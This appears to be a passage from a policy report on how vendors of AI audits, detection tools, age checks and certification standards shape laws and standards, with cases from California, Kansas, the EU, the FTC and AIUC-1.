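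The special treatment of accountants is the most valuable thing that any group of sellers obtained in either law. Accountants must register, but they count as meeting the rules on reports if they cover the required subjects and follow state accountancy law and the standards of their national institute, the AICPA. If they follow those standards, they also count as meeting all the independence rules, including any that the agency adopts later. If California finds in 2031 that auditors have become too close to developers and tightens its rules, specialist AI auditors will have to comply, but accountants can apparently keep following the AICPA's code. The AICPA is already reconsidering its independence rules and can change that code without asking the legislature.

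The exemption has a reasonable justification. Licensed accountants, unlike specialist auditors, already answer to a regulator that can bar them from practicing, and a second set of independence rules could conflict with the one they already follow. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it must notify the Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back.

### Who asked for the changes

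The drafts show which provisions the legislature adopted, but there is much less evidence of who requested them. Accountants are the obvious candidates for the July amendments and the AB 1405 exemption, but neither the AICPA nor CalCPA, the state's professional society for accountants, appears on the list of positions for either bill. They may still have made requests in private meetings. California's lobbying reports could confirm that an accounting body tried to influence the bills, but they don't show what wording it asked for.

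The Board of Accountancy opposed AB 1405 on the record, saying that the bill would create inconsistencies in who could perform audits and might lead to "overlapping regulatory responsibilities". The exemption for accountants and the referral of complaints to the board address much of that objection. An objection from a public regulator, rather than a seller, may therefore have been enough to prompt the most valuable concession in either law, even though the firms the board licenses will benefit. The trade associations pushed in the same direction in their letter, because licensed accountants most easily fit its description of certified professionals. With both objections before the legislature, accountants would quite possibly have received special treatment even if they had not lobbied for it.

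Specialist sellers took part more openly, but their effect is no easier to find. BABL AI, which audits hiring software and other systems, testified for AB 1405. A-LIGN supported the same bill, and Eticas supported SB 813. A-LIGN was not listed as a supporter in the Senate analysis of 15 August 2026, but it was listed by the time the bill was rewritten ten days later. It may have helped shape the new text or simply agreed with it. None of the legislative analyses credits these firms with an amendment.

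Audit sellers also influenced the information legislators received. The Assembly's analyses of both the 2025 and 2026 versions of AB 1405 cite a KPMG survey of more than 1,800 companies, in which 91% of business leaders called regular audits the most effective way to ensure ethical use of AI. KPMG sells audits, and it published the survey under the title *Navigating The AI Era In Financial Reporting*, a much narrower subject than the bill's. Neither point appears in the text of the analyses. In April 2025 the committee that Bauer-Kahan chairs also said her bill "legitimizes the growing market of AI auditors" and would help promote the industry. It cited BABL AI and two other firms as proof that auditors already existed.

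Fathom has the best-documented claim to influence. It sponsored SB 813, and the governor signed a law that creates IVOs. The legislature would probably not have taken up the idea in this form without Fathom's campaign. But the law lacks the features that made the idea ambitious. The state sets no safety outcomes for IVOs to verify, and developers get no presumption of compliance. Fathom also says that the roadmap California published in November, after an executive order in September, reflects its advice. This is evidence of what Fathom wanted and that it is satisfied with the result, but a campaign group has reason to claim credit for policies it likes. To prove influence, one would need to show that Fathom's advice predated the roadmap and contained something other advisers hadn't suggested.

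Neither scheme is running, so whether the public gained is still unknown. The ban on auditing one's own work and the duty to disclose an audit's limits should help. Apart from the accountants' exemption, the largest risk may be the cost of registering. The Government Operations Agency told the Senate Appropriations Committee that a register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, and the law allows annual fees up to the reasonable cost of running it. If 100 auditors registered and split the full cost equally, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A five-person laboratory might have to leave the market as a result, while an accounting firm with thousands of clients could easily pay the fee.

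## Detection companies and laws that require detection

California's records show what the legislature adopted but rarely who asked for it. The evidence is better for detection tools, because some vendors pitched their products to legislators in public and later bills closely described those products. The vendors' customers are scattered, which should make lobbying easier for the vendors under Stigler's theory.

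### How Kansas wrote a grant around one company

ZeroEyes, a Pennsylvania company founded by military veterans after the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, makes software that scans security-camera footage for visible guns. Its staff check each match before alerting the school and the police. In February 2024, its chief strategy officer, Kieran Carroll, demonstrated the product to a Kansas House committee working on the state's school budget. *Kansas bill dangles cash to persuade K-12 school districts* (Carpenter, 2024) reports that ZeroEyes had hired four lobbyists in Kansas. The committee called the session an "informational" hearing, so rival vendors did not get a turn to speak.

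An early version of the budget bill limited state grants to customers of one named company, ZeroEyes. The final version replaced the name with a list of conditions. In an Associated Press investigation, *Just 1 company appears to meet requirements in several states*, Lieb and Hanna (2024) found that only ZeroEyes met all of them. Its closest competitor, Omnilert, already had software in hundreds of schools.

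| Condition in the Kansas bill | ZeroEyes's argument for it | Omnilert's position in May 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Federal designation as anti-terrorism technology under the SAFETY Act | The government checks how a vendor builds and runs its software, and applying is free | Had applied |
| A patent covering a training database of real gun footage | A vendor without patents may not last | Had applied for a patent |
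| Customers in at least 30 states | None on its web page about the criteria | In fewer than 30 states |
| Development in the United States with no third-party or open-source data | Borrowed data exposes customers to lawsuits, and foreign development to security risks | ZeroEyes said all its competitors used third-party data |
| A constantly monitored operations centre | Outsourced monitoring serves schools badly | Offered round-the-clock monitoring |

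The bill also required the software to recognise at least 300 subclasses of firearm and 2,000 "permutations". These figures describe the range of guns the software can recognise, not how often it detects one. The full list of conditions, which the governor quoted in a message published in the Kansas Secretary of State's *House Substitute for Bill No. 387* (2024), includes no minimum detection rate and no limit on false alarms, and a vendor could have met it without showing the state any test results.

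ZeroEyes co-founder Sam Alaimo told Lieb and Hanna, "We're not paying legislators to write us into their bills," and said that legislators who wrote the company in were doing their homework. On its website, ZeroEyes (2024) defended most of the criteria and said that it supported open competition for commodities, but that in its own field "no other company comes close".

Some of the criteria are reasonable. A school might want trained people to check an alarm before armed police arrive, and federal designation involves an outside review. But the requirement for customers in 30 states measures past sales, so a new company with a better product would fail it. Only the leading vendor had an obvious reason to ask for that requirement. Together with the earlier draft that named ZeroEyes, this makes the Kansas case much stronger evidence of a seller's influence than anything in the California bills.

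Representative Kristey Williams, who chaired the committee, argued that student safety couldn't wait for a standard bidding process and that legislators had found no alternative to ZeroEyes. The bill passed by 115 to 2 and 35 to 2, but legislators were voting on the whole school budget, so the margins are weak evidence of support for the gun-detection clause.

Governor Laura Kelly vetoed the clause on 15 May 2024. She wrote that it would turn the state's school safety grants into a "no-bid contract" and stop schools from spending the money on things like communications systems or security staff. She left the $5 million in place, as the Kansas Attorney General later noted in an opinion on the veto. Schools had plenty of other uses for the money. According to Carpenter, 188 districts had applied for $14 million from the same fund the year before.

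Some people who admired the technology objected to how ZeroEyes sold it. Jason Stoddard, a school security director in Maryland who chairs a national council of such directors, called AI weapons detection "absolutely wonderful" but said it was probably not the priority for 95% of American schools. He thought the 30-state condition might be the most egregious thing he had ever read in legislation.

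### What happened to similar bills elsewhere

Lieb and Hanna found that ZeroEyes also appeared to be the only company that qualified under 2023 laws in Michigan and Utah, bills that Florida and Iowa passed in 2024, and proposals in Colorado, Louisiana and Wisconsin. Missouri's legislature offered $2.5 million in matching grants for software with the federal designation, but Governor Mike Parson vetoed the money that June. ABC News' *Missouri governor vetoes school safety initiative to fund gun-detection surveillance systems* quotes his complaint that the item "appears to describe a specific vendor's platform", though he also wanted to cut spending. Parson is a Republican and Kelly is a Democrat, so the objection came from governors of both parties.

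The approach worked in other states. Utah's law set requirements for gun-detection software, and the state then chose ZeroEyes for its public schools, according to Security Magazine's *Utah state legislature adopts gun detection technology statewide* (2024). Florida spent about $929,000 to put the system in schools in two counties.

A bill before the Louisiana Legislature called for monitoring by "highly trained analysts" and for American-made technology that used no "third-party or open-source data". Both phrases also appear in the Kansas conditions and in *Use of AI Firearm Detection Software in Schools*, a model policy from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which circulates draft bills among state legislators. The three texts almost certainly share a source. They don't identify the author, but the condition about data matches a selling point on ZeroEyes's website, and Carroll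 told Carpenter that the company had begun working with statehouses to obtain "direct appropriated money" or policy changes.

Iowa handled the problem better than Kansas by amending its bill to give vendors until 1 July 2025 to obtain the federal designation. State representative Ross Wilburn had objected that Congress created the designation to encourage companies to develop technology, not to give one of them an advantage. Omnilert (2025) announced in March 2025 that it had received the designation, three months before Iowa's deadline. Such a condition may therefore shut out competitors only temporarily, but a vendor that already qualifies can sign contracts with many schools in a year or two.

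It is harder to tell whether the schools got a system that works. In *ZeroEyes marks successful 2025 highlighted by rapid growth, expanded partnerships* (2026), ZeroEyes reports more than 1,000 confirmed gun detections since 2023. Without counts of missed guns and false matches, that figure doesn't show how accurate the system is. A ZeroEyes leaflet in the Iowa legislature's records also says the company sends alerts only for brandished guns, so a pistol in a bag or a holster won't trigger one.

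Its rival Omnilert has the same difficulty. News From The States reports that Nashville's schools had a $1 million contract with Omnilert when a student opened fire at Antioch High School in January 2025, and that the system did not detect the gun beforehand. A single failure or success isn't enough to show whether a tool is useful or worth the money.

### Why an accurate tool can be wrong about almost everything it flags

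A messaging service might carry 1 million messages, 100 of them illegal. A tool that catches 99% of the illegal messages and wrongly flags 1% of the legal ones would flag 99 illegal messages and 9,999 legal ones, so under 1% of its flags would be correct.

The vendor could still call the tool 99% accurate, because it sorts about 990,000 of the million messages correctly. A program that never flagged anything would catch nobody, but its accuracy would be even higher, at 99.99%, because it would sort 999,900 messages correctly.

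What matters to the people flagged is the share of alarms that are right:

share right = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the proportion of messages that are illegal, s is the proportion of illegal messages that the tool catches, and f is the proportion of harmless messages that it flags. When p is tiny, the result depends almost entirely on f, which vendors advertise less often.

| Per million messages | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
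| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 illegal; catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| The same, but it catches every illegal message | 100 | 9,999 | 1% |
| The same as the first row, but it wrongly flags 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| The same as the first row, but it wrongly flags 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 10,000 illegal; catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |

The last row shows how a tool can do well in a demonstration and badly in use. If the vendor tests it on a sample in which illegal messages are common, most of its alarms will be right. A law that required only a detection rate would reward the improvement in the second row, which makes almost no difference, but not the improvements in the third and fourth.

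A tool with so many false alarms can still be useful. If a person needs a minute to check each message, reading all one million would take nearly 17,000 hours. Checking only the 10,098 flagged messages would take 168 hours, which a small team could manage. But someone would still read 9,999 innocent private messages. That may be acceptable if a false alarm leads only to a brief look by a moderator, but much less so if it leads to a police report.

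In October 2025, armed police handcuffed a student in Baltimore County, Maryland, after a detection system flagged his crumpled bag of Doritos as a possible firearm. *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* (Blad, 2026) also reports repeated false alarms over notebooks, water bottles and instrument cases. Some schools in North Carolina tell students to hold their laptops above their heads as they walk through the scanners.

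### Two vendors' claims against the evidence

In November 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, brought a case against Evolv, whose walk-through scanners were then in more than 800 schools in 40 states. Evolv had advertised that its scanners would detect all weapons while ignoring harmless belongings, and that they would cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. The FTC alleged that these claims were false or unsupported.

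In October 2022, according to the FTC's complaint, an Evolv scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used to stab another student. School officials raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%, which Gizmodo reports was double the earlier rate. If half of harmless entrants set off the scanner, a school of 1,000 students would have to search about 500 of them every morning, creating the kind of queue Evolv had promised to eliminate. Evolv later advised schools to add conveyor belts and divert harmless items by hand, which the FTC thought made the system more like the cheaper metal detectors.

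Evolv had also advertised a report from a sports security centre as validation by a "fully independent third party". The *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) says that, according to the complaint, Evolv had helped design the experiment, worked with the centre to remove negative information from the report, and sponsored lunches at the centre's conferences. A careful school board that asked for third-party evidence would have received that report. Antivirus makers have also had input into how outsiders test their products.

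Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing, so no court tested the allegations. The company said it was pleased that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology". The settlement bans misleading claims about detection, false alarms and test results, and it let certain schools cancel their contracts. Blad reports that only five of the 65 districts offered this option took it. The others may have kept their contracts because they were satisfied, or because cancelling would have meant explaining to parents why the scanners were being removed and finding something to replace them.

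The second company, Workado, sold software to detect whether a person or an AI wrote a text. It advertised 98% accuracy, but in April 2025 the FTC said that independent testing on general-purpose content had found 53%, little better than chance. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) attributes the gap to the model behind the product, which had been trained or fine-tuned only on academic writing, while Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy. An accuracy figure depends on the test material as well as the tool, and it can fall sharply when the material changes.

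The FTC's final order requires Workado to have reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work, and to publish a description of that evidence alongside the claim. These conditions would be sensible for any detection tool that a legislature is about to require, but they bind only Workado, and the FTC imposed them after customers had bought the product.

Legislators still proposed making weapons scanners compulsory after the Evolv settlement. In early 2026 the Georgia House passed HB 1023, which would have required weapons detection at the main student entrances of every public school. The bill allowed ordinary metal detectors, but Blad writes that most of the deliberations were about the new AI systems. Evolv's *Georgia House Passes HB1023, Advancing Towards a New Standard for School Safety* described the bill and explained how the company could help districts prepare. *While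 Georgia’s HB 1023 Did Not Pass the Senate*, an article by another vendor, Xtract One, reports that the mandate would have covered more than 2,300 schools and that the bill died in the state Senate in April.

Evolv stood to gain from the bill, but Georgia had its own reason to act. The bill's sponsor, Chuck Efstration, represents the district that includes Apalachee High School, where a 14-year-old is accused of killing four people in 2024. Students from the school told legislators, some of them in tears, that the scanners installed since then made them feel safe. Legislators could easily have proposed such a bill without any vendor's help. Scanners also do sometimes find guns. In March 2026, Nashville police arrested a 17-year-old after an AI detector identified a loaded handgun in his backpack.

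### Thorn and the EU's message-scanning law

Thorn is an American non-profit that develops and sells software for finding child sexual abuse material online. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation that could have required messaging services to scan for such material, even in end-to-end encrypted messages, which normally only the sender and recipient can read. Opponents call it Chat Control. Such a requirement would create a very large market for software like Thorn's.

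The Commission met Thorn while preparing the proposal, and a journalist asked for four documents about the meetings. The Commission refused to release them in full. It argued that disclosure would harm Thorn's commercial interests, and that Thorn had only provided expertise and not tried to influence the proposal. In *Ombudsman regrets Commission approach to access to documents request concerning EU legislation* (2024), the European Ombudsman rejected both arguments and called the refusal maladministration. The Commission itself described the documents as concerning "business strategy on deployment of Thorn products" as well as Thorn's views on legislation.

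The Ombudsman also found that Thorn's input "significantly informed the Commission's decision-making" (Euronews, 2024). This finding was based on the Commission's impact assessment. It is stronger evidence of influence than exists for any audit firm in California, but weaker than the Kansas evidence because it doesn't identify a clause that Thorn requested. The Commission had a legitimate reason to talk to Thorn, since few other organisations know how well this software works. But Thorn was also selling the tools whose capabilities it was explaining, and the public couldn't read what it had said.

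A second complaint concerned two people who moved from Europol, the EU's police agency, to Thorn. One of them had worked at Europol on matters directly related to Thorn's interests. He told Europol about the Thorn job about two months before he left at the end of 2021, and he stayed in the same role until he left. The European Ombudsman issued its decision on Europol in February 2025.

Europol's staff committee had recommended attaching conditions to the move, but Europol approved it unconditionally. The part of Europol that made the choice apparently never considered the recommendation, because of what the Ombudsman's decision calls human error. The Ombudsman found maladministration and thought Europol should have barred the official from lobbying it for a period. Breyer, the former member of the European Parliament who made the complaint, says the official later registered as a lobbyist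 at the German parliament.

Europol replied that nothing indicated an actual conflict of interest and that it had never bought a product from Thorn. It also said the benefits to the agency and to victims of abuse had outweighed the risk. The Ombudsman did not object to how Europol had handled the case of the second person, who joined Thorn's board in 2023, because the agency had recognised a possible conflict and set conditions. She criticised Europol's procedures but did not find that either person had changed the Commission's proposal.

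ECPAT and Missing Children Europe, child-protection groups that sell no detection software, campaigned for the law alongside Thorn. They argue that people send too many images for human moderators to review, so most abuse material would go unreported without automated scanning. The calculation about the million messages supports their argument that a tool is needed, but also their opponents' argument about how many innocent people it would affect.

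A tool's accuracy also depends on what it looks for. Software that compares images with a list of known abuse images makes relatively few mistakes, because it looks for near-copies of images that a person has already checked. Software that judges new images, or tries to recognise an adult grooming a child in conversation, has no checked original to compare them with, so its results are less certain. For this second kind of software, even a 0.1% false alarm rate would produce far more false alarms than true ones.

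The negotiators have been moving away from the Commission's original plan. In November 2025 the EU's governments agreed on a version without an explicit duty to scan all private messages. Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, quotes a critic who thought this version would indirectly pressure services to scan "voluntarily". Meister (2026) reports in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* that by June 2026 governments and the European Parliament were arguing over whether services should be free to scan everyone or be obliged to scan only suspects. A sixth round of talks in September ended without agreement on private chats (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*).

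A temporary law adopted in July allows voluntary scanning of unencrypted messages until 3 April 2028 while the EU negotiates a permanent law. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that negotiators have provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content from the permanent law. They have not settled whether voluntary scanning may cover new images and grooming, or whether a judge must approve it. The next talks are due on 8 December. Nearly 600 security and privacy researchers have signed a letter urging the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning, as Breyer (2026) reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*.

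If the permanent law follows these lines, Thorn's potential market will be much smaller than it would have been under the Commission's proposal. An organisation can influence a first draft and still lose most of what it would have gained once elected politicians and the public have read the draft.

### Age checks and labels for AI media

Companies that check users' ages have campaigned openly for laws that create demand for their services. Their trade body, the Age Verification Providers Association, whose members include Yoti, argues for compulsory checks. Britain passed a law in 2017 requiring pornography sites to check ages but abandoned the plan in 2019, after vendors had built products for it. Several vendors took the government to court. The Online Safety Act 2023 reintroduced the requirement, which has applied since July 2025.

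The industry wanted this law, but so did children's charities such as Barnardo's and the NSPCC, which had campaigned for age checks and did not sell them. The rules also differ greatly from the conditions in Kansas. Ofcom, the British regulator, requires age checks to be "highly effective" and accepts several competing methods, including bank records, identity documents and face scans, so no single company could have shaped the list to favor only itself.

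Ofcom judges a method partly on its technical accuracy but sets no numerical minimum. This leaves room for better technology, but also for vendors to overstate the accuracy of existing products. When NIST tested software that estimates age from faces in 2024, the best result on visa photographs was wrong by about three years on average. Software with that margin can tell a 10-year-old from a 30-year-old but can't reliably separate 17 from 18, which is the distinction the law requires. A site can set a minimum estimated age in the twenties and ask anyone who looks younger for identity documents. This lets fewer children through, but it requires a second check, which vendors can also sell.

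Laws on labelling AI-generated media involve two kinds of product. Detection companies sell software that guesses whether a picture or recording is fake. Provenance companies attach a record of where a file came from and how it was edited. Adobe, Microsoft and the start-up Truepic helped found the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which publishes a technical specification for these records.

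California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 was a mixed result for detection companies because it supports the need for detection but requires large AI providers to meet part of that need for free. Those providers must put hidden markers in the media their systems generate and offer the public a free tool for recognising that media. A 2025 amendment went further toward provenance by requiring large platforms to recognise origin data that follows widely adopted specifications from an established standards body.

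C2PA's specification fits that description, and companies whose products already follow it have an advantage. But the resemblance doesn't show that C2PA drafted the clause, since legislators who wanted labels to work across platforms would have needed some common format anyway. Rivals can use the specification without paying for a licence, whereas Omnilert would have needed customers in more states to meet the 30-state condition in Kansas.

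## Standards and certificates written by firms that sell against them

Companies can ignore a technical specification such as C2PA's until a law, a customer or an insurer gives them a reason to follow it. By then, some of the companies that wrote it may already be selling the products or certificates that other companies need. Standards committees also publish much less than legislatures, so it is usually harder to find out who asked for a requirement than it was in Kansas.

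### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as software that helps employers choose staff, to manage risks, use suitable data and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. It doesn't say how accurate is accurate enough. The Act leaves such details to harmonised standards, which gain legal force in five steps:

1. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations, to write standards for particular parts of the law.
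2. Experts on their joint AI committee, JTC 21, draft the text.
3. The public can comment on the draft. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), published by Europe's trade union confederation, people can do this without belonging to a national standards body.
4. The national standards bodies vote.
5. The Commission checks the text against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

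From then on, a company that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities treat it as complying with the parts of the law that the standard covers. A company may use another method, but it has to show that the method is good enough, so most will prefer the standard. In February 2026 the European Commission reported that no AI standard had completed these steps and that it was concerned about the delay.

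Customers can make a standard compulsory for their suppliers by requiring it in their contracts, as the US defence department has done for cybersecurity. Insurers can have a similar effect by refusing to cover companies without a certificate.

### Who drafts Europe's AI standards

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct limits what participants can reveal about who else takes part. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to reconstruct the list for *Bias baked in* (2025). It searched LinkedIn for people who said they worked on JTC 21 and added others whom colleagues had named in posts or conference profiles.

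It found 143 people, of whom 54 represented corporations and 24 represented consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. The remaining 29 must belong to other categories, such as public bodies.

The count is incomplete, because the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200 and Corporate Europe Observatory couldn't confirm everyone's membership. The group saw no reason to think that some kinds of member were more likely than others to advertise their role, but a consultant looking for clients has more reason than a civil servant to mention the committee on LinkedIn.

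The committee's secretariat did not answer the group's request for a membership list. The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, accepted that large corporations usually have more resources than non-profits "even when the latter mobilise everything they can". Later, in March 2025, a committee task group led by ETUC sent members a questionnaire. The Commission says the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts, but outsiders can't check this because the results are on a platform that requires a login.

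Both counts could be roughly right. If the 24 consultants in the LinkedIn sample had described themselves as independent, corporations would have had only 38% of the members and everyone else 62%. The dispute may depend largely on whom the consultants work for, which they don't have to disclose publicly. One anonymous participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions turned out to have the same line manager.

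Corporate Europe Observatory was mainly worried about technology companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, which would have to follow the standards. It didn't separately count firms that would sell compliance checks, but it found two members from DEKRA, a German testing company, and several each from Deloitte and EY. EY could also have been asked to assess the draft standards, as it had done for the Commission in other fields, but the Commission is using its own staff for AI.

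Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman and asked for rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflicts of interest. The Commission replied that such a rule would exclude AI providers and deprive the committee of their expertise. That is a good argument against banning people with conflicts, but a weak one against making them name their employers and clients. The Commission says that even its own officials can see only which national body appointed each expert.

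The Ombudsman's decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration, partly because the Commission reviews the substance of each standard before approving it. She still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open. The review is a safeguard against bad standards, but it doesn't reveal whose proposal led to a standard.

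### What the testing industry wanted from the AI Act

The TÜV association represents German companies that inspect cars, lifts and industrial equipment. When the EU was negotiating the AI Act, the association argued for mandatory independent checks of all high-risk AI systems. Its members would have been obvious candidates for the work, though consumer groups, which sold no inspections, also wanted more outside checks.

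The association didn't get the rules it wanted. Most providers of high-risk systems may assess themselves, which Corporate Europe Observatory describes as an important win for industry lobbying. An outside body must still check AI in products that already need such a check, including many medical devices. It must also check certain biometric systems if the provider hasn't fully applied harmonised standards. As with California's failed audit duties, the companies that would have paid for the checks had more influence than those that would have sold them.

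The rule on biometrics also gives testing companies on JTC 21 a reason not to help finish a good standard, because it would give some potential clients the option of doing without them. They could still gain from the work if they learned from it how to sell voluntary certificates, so their presence on the committee isn't evidence of which outcome they prefer.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company assigns responsibility, assesses risks, keeps records and reviews its work. A certificate shows that the company has such a management system, but not how any particular model behaves. Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, warns in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (2026) that an audit of the management system would miss a biased hiring model.

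This limitation caused a long dispute in JTC 21. An expert who sat on both the European and the international committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies had pushed for ISO/IEC 42001 to serve as the AI Act's quality management standard. Marta Janczarski, a Microsoft employee, had edited the international text and was also editing the European one for JTC 21. If the push had succeeded, companies could have used a certificate they might already hold as evidence of complying with the Act, and certifiers could have sold a much more valuable product.

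Hallensleben objected that ISO/IEC 42001 is about an organisation and its processes, whereas the AI Act is about products. The Commission also found that the standard defines risk as risk to the organisation, while the Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and rights. It therefore ruled the standard unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement, and JTC 21 agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where necessary.

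The technology companies failed to get the existing standard adopted, but the argument delayed work on its replacement by more than a year. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that such delays were deliberate. They offered no proof, and companies that had already adapted to one standard had an ordinary reason to want to keep it. International texts still strongly influence the committee. More than a third of the standards it was developing closely resembled ISO and IEC documents.

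A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (2025), adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules that all certifiers of management systems must follow. Certifiers must use auditors who are competent in AI and allow enough time for each audit. The general rules also bar them from consulting on management systems. These requirements make it harder to win business by offering a one-day audit at half the price, the kind of undercutting that worried A-LIGN's Patrick Sullivan. They also raise costs for new firms, and they don't require anyone to test a model.

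Brown gives a seller's own account of influencing an audit rule, which is a rarer kind of evidence. The European Commission based its method for auditing large platforms under the Digital Services Act on ISAE 3000, the accountants' general assurance standard. Brown writes that his company, BABL AI, was among those whose campaigning helped bring this about. He thinks the decision was right because ISAE 3000 already had workable rules on independence, evidence and reporting.

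He also acknowledges that most of the requirements in the early audits were procedural, such as whether a platform had documented its systems, and that the large accounting firms could handle those. Auditors struggled to assess how the algorithms behaved, because there were few agreed criteria and each firm had to devise its own. That lack of criteria would have existed under any reporting standard, but choosing ISAE 3000 meant that the part of the job accountants already knew how to do was ready first. BABL AI isn't an accounting firm, so the rule it supported also helped some much larger competitors.

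### One company's part in AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) publishes AIUC-1, a standard for the security and reliability of AI agents, accredits the auditors who check companies against it, and sells insurance for AI agents. Separate organisations usually perform these roles. For ISO/IEC 42001, for example, ISO and IEC publish the standard, a national body such as UKAS accredits the certifiers, and none of them sells insurance.

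AIUC-1 goes further than a management-system certificate because testers attack the agent itself. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to auditors, describes thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents, with new tests at least every quarter. KPMG (2026) reported more than 900 technical tests of an agent it had built, covering problems including invented answers and instructions hidden in the agent's inputs. Quarterly tests suit a product whose behaviour can change after an update, and they also bring repeat business to whoever performs them.

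AIUC's standard is some evidence that sellers don't always prefer paperwork. AIUC could have written a cheaper checklist, but an insurer needs to know how often an agent will fail, and written policies are a poor guide to that.

According to the auditor Schellman, AIUC developed the standard with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and the research organisation MITRE, and more than 60 security leaders belong to its consortium. Many of them work for companies that buy AI agents and would suffer if the certificate were worthless. But KPMG, which holds a certificate, has also joined the consortium, so it now helps to shape the standard.

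AIUC manages the conflict between its roles partly by leaving audits to other firms. According to a consultant's listing on AWS Marketplace, an auditor may not also help the client prepare, which prevents auditors from judging their own advice. Sensiba, an accounting firm, says AIUC accredits new auditors provisionally and has someone observe them at work. But AIUC still decides who may audit, and it profits when more companies want certificates. In February 2026, Schellman was the only accredited auditor.

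AIUC's other answer is that insurance gives it a reason to be strict, because it may have to help pay for the damage if it insures an agent that it should have failed. Rajiv Dattani, one of its founders, discussed the idea in a podcast with Schellman, *AIUC-1*. Neely (2026) similarly argues in *AIUC $40m* that the premium "becomes the audit" because an underwriter has to price weaknesses that a framework only describes. The title refers to the $40 million that AIUC has raised from investors.

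How well this works depends on who bears the losses. Suppose a careless certificate raises the yearly chance of a $5 million claim from 1% to 3%. The expected cost of claims rises by $100,000 a year. If AIUC bore all of that, it would expect to lose money by passing a weak agent to keep a client who brought in $60,000 a year. If other insurers had taken on 90% of the risk, AIUC's share of the extra cost would be only $10,000, and it would expect to make money by passing the agent. The other insurers would then have reason to check AIUC's work, but they would need enough claims to notice a pattern. AI agents are new, and the podcast's topics include synthetic loss data, which can stand in for real claims when there are few.

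AIUC also pays no claims when a certified agent that it doesn't insure fails, or when an agent causes harm that its policies exclude, so insurance losses give it no reason to prevent those failures. A bank might have a claim if its coding agent deletes its records, but a job applicant whom an agent unfairly rejects might not, unless the applicant can win a lawsuit that the policy covers. An insurer has a reason to prevent expensive, insurable failures, but the public cares about other failures too.

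### How the accountants' institute joined in

The AICPA and AIUC announced a joint AI assurance certification in October 2026. They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). According to the Journal of Accountancy, it is still in a pilot phase and is expected to launch fully in early 2027.

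AIUC supplies technical tests but has no long record as a standard-setter. The AICPA supplies the SOC 2 report, which corporate customers recognise but which was not designed to show how an AI agent behaves. The AICPA also writes the SOC 2 criteria, and ten days after the announcement a trade magazine covered its consultation on changing them (Umesh 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). Only licensed accountants may issue SOC 2 reports. Accountants therefore have a strong position in the combined product, even though much of what is new in it comes from elsewhere.

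In her Fortune column, Desai called the offering "a promising step toward more rigorous assessments". Her company, Schellman, is an accounting firm and the first AIUC-1 auditor, so it is unusually well placed to sell both parts of the offering.

No law requires the combined certificate, but California's Government Operations Agency could give it some legal weight by identifying AIUC-1 or SOC 2 as a standard under SB 813. The certificate would then help its buyers in lawsuits, even though private organisations designed it and no legislator voted on its contents.

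### The testing company that sued the antivirus industry

Cybersecurity had a similar argument over who should write the rules for tests. NSS Labs, a Texas company, tested security products and published ratings. In early 2017 it rated CrowdStrike's Falcon software "caution". CrowdStrike called the tests faulty and incomplete and asked a court to stop publication. TechTarget reports that a judge refused and that NSS released the results at the industry's main conference.

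The wider dispute concerned the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include both antivirus makers and testing laboratories. The makers outnumber the laboratories, according to *Ruling dismisses antitrust claims against AMTSO*, a summary by the law firm Schwabe. In May 2018 AMTSO adopted its first standard for conducting tests. NSS opposed the standard and sued AMTSO, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET that September under US antitrust law.

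NSS claimed that the vendors had agreed to refuse testing by any laboratory that did not follow the AMTSO standard (MSSP Alert's *NSS Labs Sues CrowdStrike, ESET, Symantec Claiming Security Testing Conspiracy*). It also alleged that they had threatened not to do business with testers who voted against the standard (Competition Policy International's *NSS Labs files antitrust suit against multiple cybersecurity vendors*). If that was true, laboratories had to follow the standard to have any products to test, even though it was officially voluntary.

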